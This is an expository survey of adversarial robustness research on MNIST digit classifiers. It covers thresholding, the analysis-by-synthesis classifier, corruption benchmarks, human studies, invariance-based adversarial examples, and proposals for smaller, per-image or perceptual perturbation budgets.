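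Thresholds can even help an attacker whose changes are limited in Euclidean length. A network that rounds its input treats a blank pixel raised to just over 0.5 as full ink, so the attacker needs only about half the change required to fill the pixel in. A grey pixel at 0.45 needs a change of just over 0.05. This may be why rounding made the ordinary network slightly easier to fool by this measure.

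The Euclidean results also depended heavily on the attack. Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy even against perturbations of length 4.5, and a gradient-based attack in the later tests needed a median length of 4.8. An attack that uses only the network's outputs needed a median of 1.4. Thresholds would explain the gap, because the gradient of a threshold filter is zero at every blank pixel and so doesn't show an attacker that more ink there would matter.

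Schott and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it until a classifier was at least 90% confident that it showed a 1. This produced unrecognisable images for both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network, but not for ABS.

### Classification by reconstruction

A classifier normally goes from pixels to a class. ABS goes the other way and asks how well each digit's own model can reproduce the image:

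1. For each digit, train a separate generative model, here a variational autoencoder, on images of that digit only. Its decoder turns a short list of numbers, the code, into an image.
2. Given a new image, try 8,000 random codes in each model. Start from the best one and improve it with 50 gradient steps.
3. Score digit c by the quality of its best reconstruction:

   ℓ_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − penalty(z) ] + constant,

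   where z is the code, G_c(z) is the image it produces, σ sets how much error the model tolerates, and the penalty discourages unusual codes. The score approximates a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the logarithm of how probable the model for c makes the image.
4. Choose the digit with the highest score. A small constant added to every class's evidence keeps the confidence low when no model fits.

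Suppose the best reconstructions of an image as a 4 and as a 9 are G₄ and G₉. Ignoring the penalty, class 4's lead is the difference between the two squared errors. If the codes stay the same, a perturbation δ changes this lead by −2δ · (G₉ − G₄), so an attacker can reduce it only by changing pixels where the two reconstructions differ. The rule resembles Tanay and Griffin's nearest centroid classifier, except that each class has a reconstruction that can adapt to the image instead of a fixed average.

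For example, suppose the image matches G₄ exactly and G₉ has ten extra pixels of ink along the top. Class 4 leads by 10. Adding 0.1 to every pixel has a Euclidean length of 2.8 but reduces the lead only to 8. Filling the ten pixels to half strength has a length of 1.6 and reduces the lead to zero. This more efficient attack draws a half-inked bar across the top of the 4, which might also make a human reader unsure whether the digit is a 4 or a 9.

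However, ABS kept only 8% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.3. The formula suggests why. If the reconstructions differed by 0.2 at 250 pixels, instead of by 1 at ten, the lead would still be 10, but changing each of those 250 pixels by 0.1 would remove it. When blurry differences are spread over many pixels, small changes add up, which is also what makes linear classifiers fragile. Rounding the pixels raised accuracy to 77%, so ABS also needed a threshold.

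Schott and colleagues could also guarantee some robustness. A perturbation of length ε changes the distance to any fixed reconstruction by at most ε. If G₄ is 2 away from the image and the nearest possible 9 is 4 away, no perturbation shorter than 1 can bring the image closer to a 9 than to G₄. Their guarantees averaged 0.69 over the test digits, assuming the search finds the best reconstructions. The median of 2.3 in the table is less certain because it comes from attacks, and the search inside ABS makes gradients hard to compute. They therefore used estimated gradients and an attack designed for ABS, but a better attack might succeed with smaller perturbations.

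"Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST" describes the adversarial images for its analysis-by-synthesis (ABS) classifier as lying close to the boundary people perceive between two digits. The evidence is a set of pictures, with one randomly chosen digit per class, and no labels were collected from other people. ABS also scaled poorly, reaching only 54% accuracy in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10.

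### Corruptions that no attacker chose

A network that had learned strokes and loops should also cope with changes not designed to fool it. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 15 corruptions to the MNIST test digits, at strengths they judged by inspection to leave the digits readable. The table gives accuracy on some of these corruptions.

| Corruption | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network | ABS |
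|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.22% | 98.40% | 98.99% |
| Brightness | 97.32% | 44.64% | 98.08% |
| Impulse noise | 95.20% | 57.47% | 97.10% |
| Fog | 91.68% | 65.21% | 52.14% |
| Stripe | 91.47% | 62.54% | 24.39% |
| Zigzag line | 91.79% | 70.09% | 96.19% |
| Shift | 56.33% | 53.75% | 50.24% |
| Edges only | 67.17% | 79.76% | 62.81% |
| Mean of all 15 corruptions and the clean digits | 91.21% | 80.06% | 82.46% |

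The PGD-trained network made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one. The two networks had different designs, which could explain some of the difference, but a second PGD-trained design had a mean accuracy of 78.86%, calculated the same way, and fell to 10.36% on brightness, about the level of guessing. Mu and Gilmer link the losses to thresholding. For instance, people can still read a digit after brightening lifts its background from 0 to 0.6, but that change would push every blank pixel over a threshold of 0.5, and the later layers would receive the whole image as ink.

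Shifting the digit made all three classifiers much less accurate. Adversarial training with a small per-pixel budget does not expose a network to digits in new positions, so there is no reason to expect it to remove a dependence on position.

ABS had its worst result on the stripe perturbation, which swaps black and white in a vertical band through the centre. Strokes in the band disappear and gaps fill with ink, where digits differ most. A person can follow a stroke through the inversion, but in a score based on pixel-by-pixel error, the inverted band counts as evidence against the right digit. ABS compares ink at particular places, which falls short of representing a loop.

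*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also found severe drops in accuracy on MNIST-C for adversarially trained networks, including those trained with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length. Networks trained on noisy digits did significantly better than the ordinary baseline, and random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5 per pixel worked best. Noise that strong pushes about one in six blank pixels above 0.5, so a threshold on single pixels can't remove it. The network probably has to combine evidence from neighbouring pixels, which is closer to detecting a stroke.

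### Images on which classifiers disagree

MNIST-C starts from digits whose labels are known. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, instead build images on which two classifiers disagree and ask people what they see. For classifiers A and B and two digits, say 7 and 3, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels to raise

min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) },

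where p_A(7) is the probability A gives to the presence of a 7. If A gives 0.9 to 7 and 0.1 to 3, while B gives 0.8 to 3 and 0.2 to 7, the score is 0.8. Golan and colleagues required at least 0.75. At least one of the classifiers must then be wrong, whatever the image shows, so the method doesn't have to assume that a small change leaves the digit's identity intact.

Golan and colleagues used nine MNIST classifiers and showed 30 people 720 of these images, mixed with 100 ordinary test digits. For each image, people rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present, and could give zero to all of them. The researchers then correlated the ratings with each classifier's outputs.

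ABS predicted the ratings best. A simple density estimator that compares pixels with the training digits came next, followed by a version of a capsule network that classifies by reconstruction and a network trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. The network trained with a limit on the largest pixel change did significantly worse, as did the ordinary networks, so the norm used in adversarial training affected how well a network predicted the ratings. Images designed to make the Euclidean-trained network and an ordinary one disagree showed traces of recognisable digits, and people tended to agree with the Euclidean-trained network about them. These results are better evidence than accuracy under attack that training can bring a network's responses closer to human ones.

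The average of the other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any classifier did. On the ordinary test digits alone, ABS and the density estimator matched people less well than the conventional networks did.

The density estimator's second place also limits what can be inferred from the ranking about genuine features. The estimator has no detectors for strokes or closure and only measures how close an image's pixels are to those of stored digits. Many of the test images looked like noise to people, and a classifier can match human judgments of those images just by giving every digit a low probability when its training set contains nothing similar. ABS can do the same, so its higher correlation doesn't show that it recognises a 9 by its loop.

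## When the digit changes and the classifier does not notice

A classifier that labels every image "4" is useless, but no perturbation can change its answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use this extreme case to show why resistance to perturbations isn't enough. Attacks such as PGD test only whether a feature's response is stable. A genuine feature's response must also change when a new stroke turns a 4 into a 9.

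### Two opposite errors

Let f(x) be the classifier's answer for an image x, and let O(x) be the digit people read, or "none" if they read no digit. Suppose the classifier gets x right, so that f(x) = O(x), and we change x to x′ within the perturbation budget. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two ways the classifier can then go wrong.

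| Error | Classifier's answer | Digit people read |
|---|---|---|
| Successful adversarial perturbation | Changes: f(x′) ≠ f(x) | Stays: O(x′) = O(x) |
| Invariance failure | Stays: f(x′) = f(x) | Changes to another digit: O(x′) ≠ O(x) |

The usual robustness score does not use the last column. It counts every changed answer within the budget as an error, on the assumption that people still read the original digit. If x′ shows a 9, the score therefore penalizes a classifier for answering "9" and rewards it for still answering "4".

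The definition of an invariance failure also needs a perturbation budget. Without one, any 8 that a network misread as a 3 would count as an invariance failure for every 3 in the dataset.

The definition excludes images in which people no longer read any digit. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies that case by making large changes to images while keeping the network's answer correct. On MNIST, networks stayed almost fully confident after changes of Euclidean length about 11. But a second network of a different design also kept the original label on about 97% of these images, so the digit may often have remained readable. The evidence that images became unreadable comes mainly from photographs, and the test with people had only five participants.

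### Turning an 8 into a 3

To find invariance failures, Tramèr and colleagues needed small changes that alter the digit people read. Their method for changing few pixels has five steps:

1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and collect training images of the other nine digits.
2. Rotate these images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. People should still read the same digits.
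3. Find the transformed image closest to the 8, perhaps a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half of full ink, and group them into clusters.
5. Apply different combinations of clusters to the 8, and use a generative model to choose the result that looks most like a real digit of the new class.

The last step removes unnecessary changes. Opening the left side of the 8 may be enough to make a 3, even if the 3 from the training set also has a thicker base. This step halved the number of changed pixels on average, and the successful images differed from the originals by about 26 pixels.

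When the budget limits the largest pixel change, the method picks a similar-looking target class, such as 4 or 7 for a 1. It then changes every pixel's value towards the corresponding value in an aligned image of that class, as far as the budget allows. Neither version uses a classifier, so the same images can test any network.

Tramèr and colleagues applied the automatic methods to 100 random test digits, and one of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified 100 images each, half of which were unaltered. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new digit.

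| Kind of edit | Edits that changed the digit people read |
|---|---|
| Few pixels, automatic | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automatic | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

Confusion about ordinary digits can't explain these results, because everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered images. The 55% is less certain, because Tramèr and colleagues also report 34 images for which people kept the original label and 18 on which they reached no consensus, for a total of 107. The text of the 2019 version gives 48 successes instead of 55, which would make the total 100.

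The percentages are lower limits, since a better search might find more digits that can be changed into another digit within the budget. The jump from 37% to 88% at a budget of 0.4 shows how much the automatic method missed.

### How often networks follow the change

The next table covers only the edits that changed people's reading and shows how often each network gave the new digit.

| Network | Few pixels | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
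|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ResNet-18) | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, largest pixel change 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, Euclidean length 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Defence against few-pixel changes | 38% | 19% | 27% |

Every robust network did worse than the ordinary one in every column. By the usual score, binary ABS keeps 60% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.4, but its labels matched people's on only 8% of the edited digits within that budget.

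The samples are small, however. At a budget of 0.3, only 21 images changed which digit people saw, so the ordinary network's 33% is seven images. The comparison also depends on which ordinary network is used. In the 2019 version by Jacobsen and colleagues, the ordinary network scored 54% on the few-pixel edits, slightly below ABS and the network trained with a budget of 0.3. The five robust networks had the same scores in both versions, so much of the gap in that column comes from the change of ordinary network.

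Tramèr and colleagues made a better comparison by using the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues and varying only the training budget. Agreement with people fell as the budget rose, and even budgets below 0.1 reduced it. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 lost most of its robustness beyond that budget, with only 6% accuracy under PGD at 0.3, but it still missed more changed digits at 0.3 than an undefended network.

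Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same pattern with one fixed design, using 100 hand-edited digits from the earlier study. They also trained on both kinds of image together. Ten people labelled 500 automatically edited digits for this training, and the most common answer became the label.

| Training | Clean digits | PGD, up to 0.3 per pixel | Agreement with people on edited digits |
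|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial plus edited digits | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Combined training recovered more than half of the lost agreement but scored about ten points lower under PGD. The absolute figures may be unreliable, because 99.9% on clean digits would mean that a single network with two convolutional layers beat the committee of 35 networks, which had 0.23% error.

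Certified networks are the clearest example. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the network's answer for a given image. Tramèr and colleagues took a network with 87% certified accuracy at a budget of 0.4 and tested it on all 100 automatic edits made at that budget. It gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. People had changed their reading of 37 images, so a network that never changed its answer would also score 63%. On the hand edits, the network agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees that the answer stays the same, and an unchanged answer is wrong when the edit changes the digit people see.

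### The tradeoff, premise by premise

The certified network illustrates a short argument:

1. The classifier correctly reads an image x as a 4.
2. Some image x′ within the budget of x is one that people read as a 9.
3. The classifier gives the same answer for every image within the budget of x.
4. Therefore it answers "4" for x′, which is wrong.

The conclusion follows for any network design. Robust training aims to make the third premise true, and the human study supports the second for many MNIST digits. Reducing the budget until it contains no 9 makes the second premise false, but it may also exclude harmless changes to the 4 that the classifier should ignore.

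Suppose an open 4 has 100 inked pixels and 684 blank ones, and moving it by one pixel fills 20 blank pixels and empties 20 inked ones.

| Change to the 4 | Largest pixel change | Euclidean length | Pixels changed | Digit people read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black bar of ten pixels closes the top | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 9 |
| Black dot in a corner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Haze of 0.2 on every blank pixel | 0.2 | 5.2 | 684 | 4 |
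| Whole digit moves by one pixel | 1 | 6.3 | 40 | 4 |

Schott and colleagues tested a budget of 12 pixels, which includes the bar, so a classifier that is robust at that budget must misread the resulting 9. A budget of 0.3 per pixel excludes the bar, but it also excludes the harmless dot. With Euclidean length, any budget large enough to guarantee robustness to the haze also includes the bar.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human reading if every image people read as a 4 is closer to x than any image they read as another digit. None of the three norms meets this condition. They also prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as classifying digits perfectly. Given such a distance and one example of each digit, a program could assign any new image to the class of its nearest example and always be right. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned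 distance, which is 0 between two images of the same digit and 1 between images of different digits.

A classifier could read all four images in the table correctly, but it would fail a robustness test with a Euclidean budget of 5.2, because its answer would change from 4 to 9 when the bar appeared. The conflict is between correct answers and constant answers within a norm ball. Calling this tradeoff "fundamental" can suggest that every classifier must make at least one of the two errors, which the argument doesn't show.

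### Why one good cue can be enough

Ordinary networks also miss real changes, as the 33% in the table of networks shows. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, attribute this partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. For each image, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. If the low foot of a centred 9 already brings that probability to 0.999, the loss is about 0.001, and learning to respond to the loop as well could reduce it by no more than that.

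To examine what a network leaves unused, they built an invertible one, which loses no information about the image. Ten of its final values serve as logits, z_s, and the others, z_n, play no part in the answer. The information that an image x carries about its label y then splits into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The last term is what the unused values add about the label once the logits are known. Cross-entropy training increases the first term on the right. If the logits already determine the label on the training data, the last term is zero, even though the unused values may also describe the digit well. A separate classifier trained only on the unused values had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% from the logits.

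Jacobsen and colleagues then combined the logits of one digit with the unused values of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second digit but had exactly the same logits as the first. This worked for virtually any pair of digits. The changes have no size limit, and the combinations of values never occurred in training, so the result is weak evidence about small edits. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a finding by Engstrom and colleagues that adversarially trained networks rarely gave nearly equal logits to images of different classes. Robust training may therefore reduce this kind of invariance in the logits while making the predicted digit too insensitive to small changes in the image.

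Two datasets with planted cues test the explanation more directly. In one, the position of a single pixel on the left border revealed the class of every training digit, and the test images lacked this pixel. In the other, each class had its own type of background texture during training, but the test images paired digits and textures at random. All the networks had training errors below 1%.

| Network and loss | Test error without the pixel | Test error with random textures |
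|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible, modified loss | 34.73% | 59.99% |

Removing the pixel leaves the digit unchanged, so the resulting errors show dependence on a spurious cue. In the dataset with random textures, the digit can change while the texture stays the same, so errors there are closer to an invariance failure. A classifier that used only texture would be right by chance one time in ten, an error rate of 90%. The ResNet's error rate was 87.83%, so it had learned to use almost nothing of the digit's shape.

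The modified loss adds a second classifier, trained to recover the label from the unused values, and trains the main network to make that classifier fail. This pushes class information into the logits. For the same invertible design, the modified loss cut the errors by about 22 and 14 points, but they remained high.

Adversarial training can make a classifier rely on a worse cue. Tramèr and colleagues describe "overly robust" features, which predict the label in the dataset and survive changes large enough to alter the real digit. In MNIST, one such feature is the number of pixels darker than 0.5, which is fairly predictive of an 8 and resists perturbations of 0.4 per pixel. In their simplified model, the true class depends on a value of +0.5 or −0.5, and a cue that usually has the same sign is +1 or −1. A perturbation of 0.6 can reverse the true class but not the cue. Training against perturbations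 of that size therefore rewards a classifier for using the cue instead of the value that determines the class.

Rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training was meant to break spurious shape cues. The networks agreed with people more often as a result, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### Smaller budgets, variable budgets and perceptual distances

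One reply is that robust training should use smaller budgets. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) cites an observation by Yang and colleagues that typical budgets are much smaller than the distance between classes, but that distance is measured between images in a dataset. MNIST contains few half-faded 8s with a faint opening on the left, so two classes can be far apart in the data even when a much smaller change to an image would make people read it as another digit.

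*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) gives the reply more theoretical support by proving that the best robust classifier stays close to the most accurate one. The greatest distance between their decision regions is at most a constant times the perturbation budget epsilon if the ideal boundary is smooth, and a constant times the square root of epsilon if it has corners, so a small budget can do only limited damage.

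The theorem covers two classes and classifiers of unlimited flexibility, and it assumes that every possible image has some chance of occurring. MNIST fits that last assumption poorly because it has almost no data near the edited digits. The version for finite training sets needs at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) images, where d is the number of pixels. For ε = 0.1 and 784 pixels, that number has more than 1,100 digits. The most accurate classifier for the dataset may also rely on a cue that people ignore, in which case staying close to that classifier would not help. The experiments with budgets below 0.1 suggest that real networks face some tradeoff even at those budgets.

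Another option is to give each image its own budget. Jacobsen and colleagues noticed in 2019 that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other, so a single budget may suit a 0 but not a 4. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes max-margin adversarial training, which chooses each image's budget to maximise that image's margin. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) more crudely gives half of the images the full budget and the rest none.

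Neither rule accounts for when people start to read a different digit. A network that already ignores the top of a 4 could have a large margin there and receive a large budget, which would reinforce the mistake. Individual budgets also can't remove the conflict in the table of changes to a 4, because the bar and the haze both start from the same image.

Perceptual distances address that conflict by replacing pixel norms with a measure closer to human judgment, usually based on the internal responses of a large network. Tramèr and colleagues' proof rules out an easy perfect distance, but an imperfect one could still be much better than a pixel norm. However, these distances share the weaknesses of the networks they are built on, and *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes that they are vulnerable to attack. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can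 Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports the same problem in two popular distances, LPIPS and DreamSim, and uses adversarially trained networks to build more robust versions. That work concerns photographs, and it relies on the same kind of training that made digit networks too rigid.

Whichever distance a method uses, a test needs both changes that should alter the answer and changes that shouldn't. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) shows how the choice of these changes can mislead. Its networks solve graph problems, and a program can compute the correct answer after every edit, so no human labels are needed. In one type of network, training for invariance reduced wrong reactions to harmless edits from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%. The network still seemed to react properly to real changes when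 the edits were made to the original part of the graph. But when the edits attached new parts that changed the correct answer, the training had made the network less responsive. Similarly, a digit test that only closes the tops of 4s could fail to detect that a network no longer responds when an 8 is opened into a 3.
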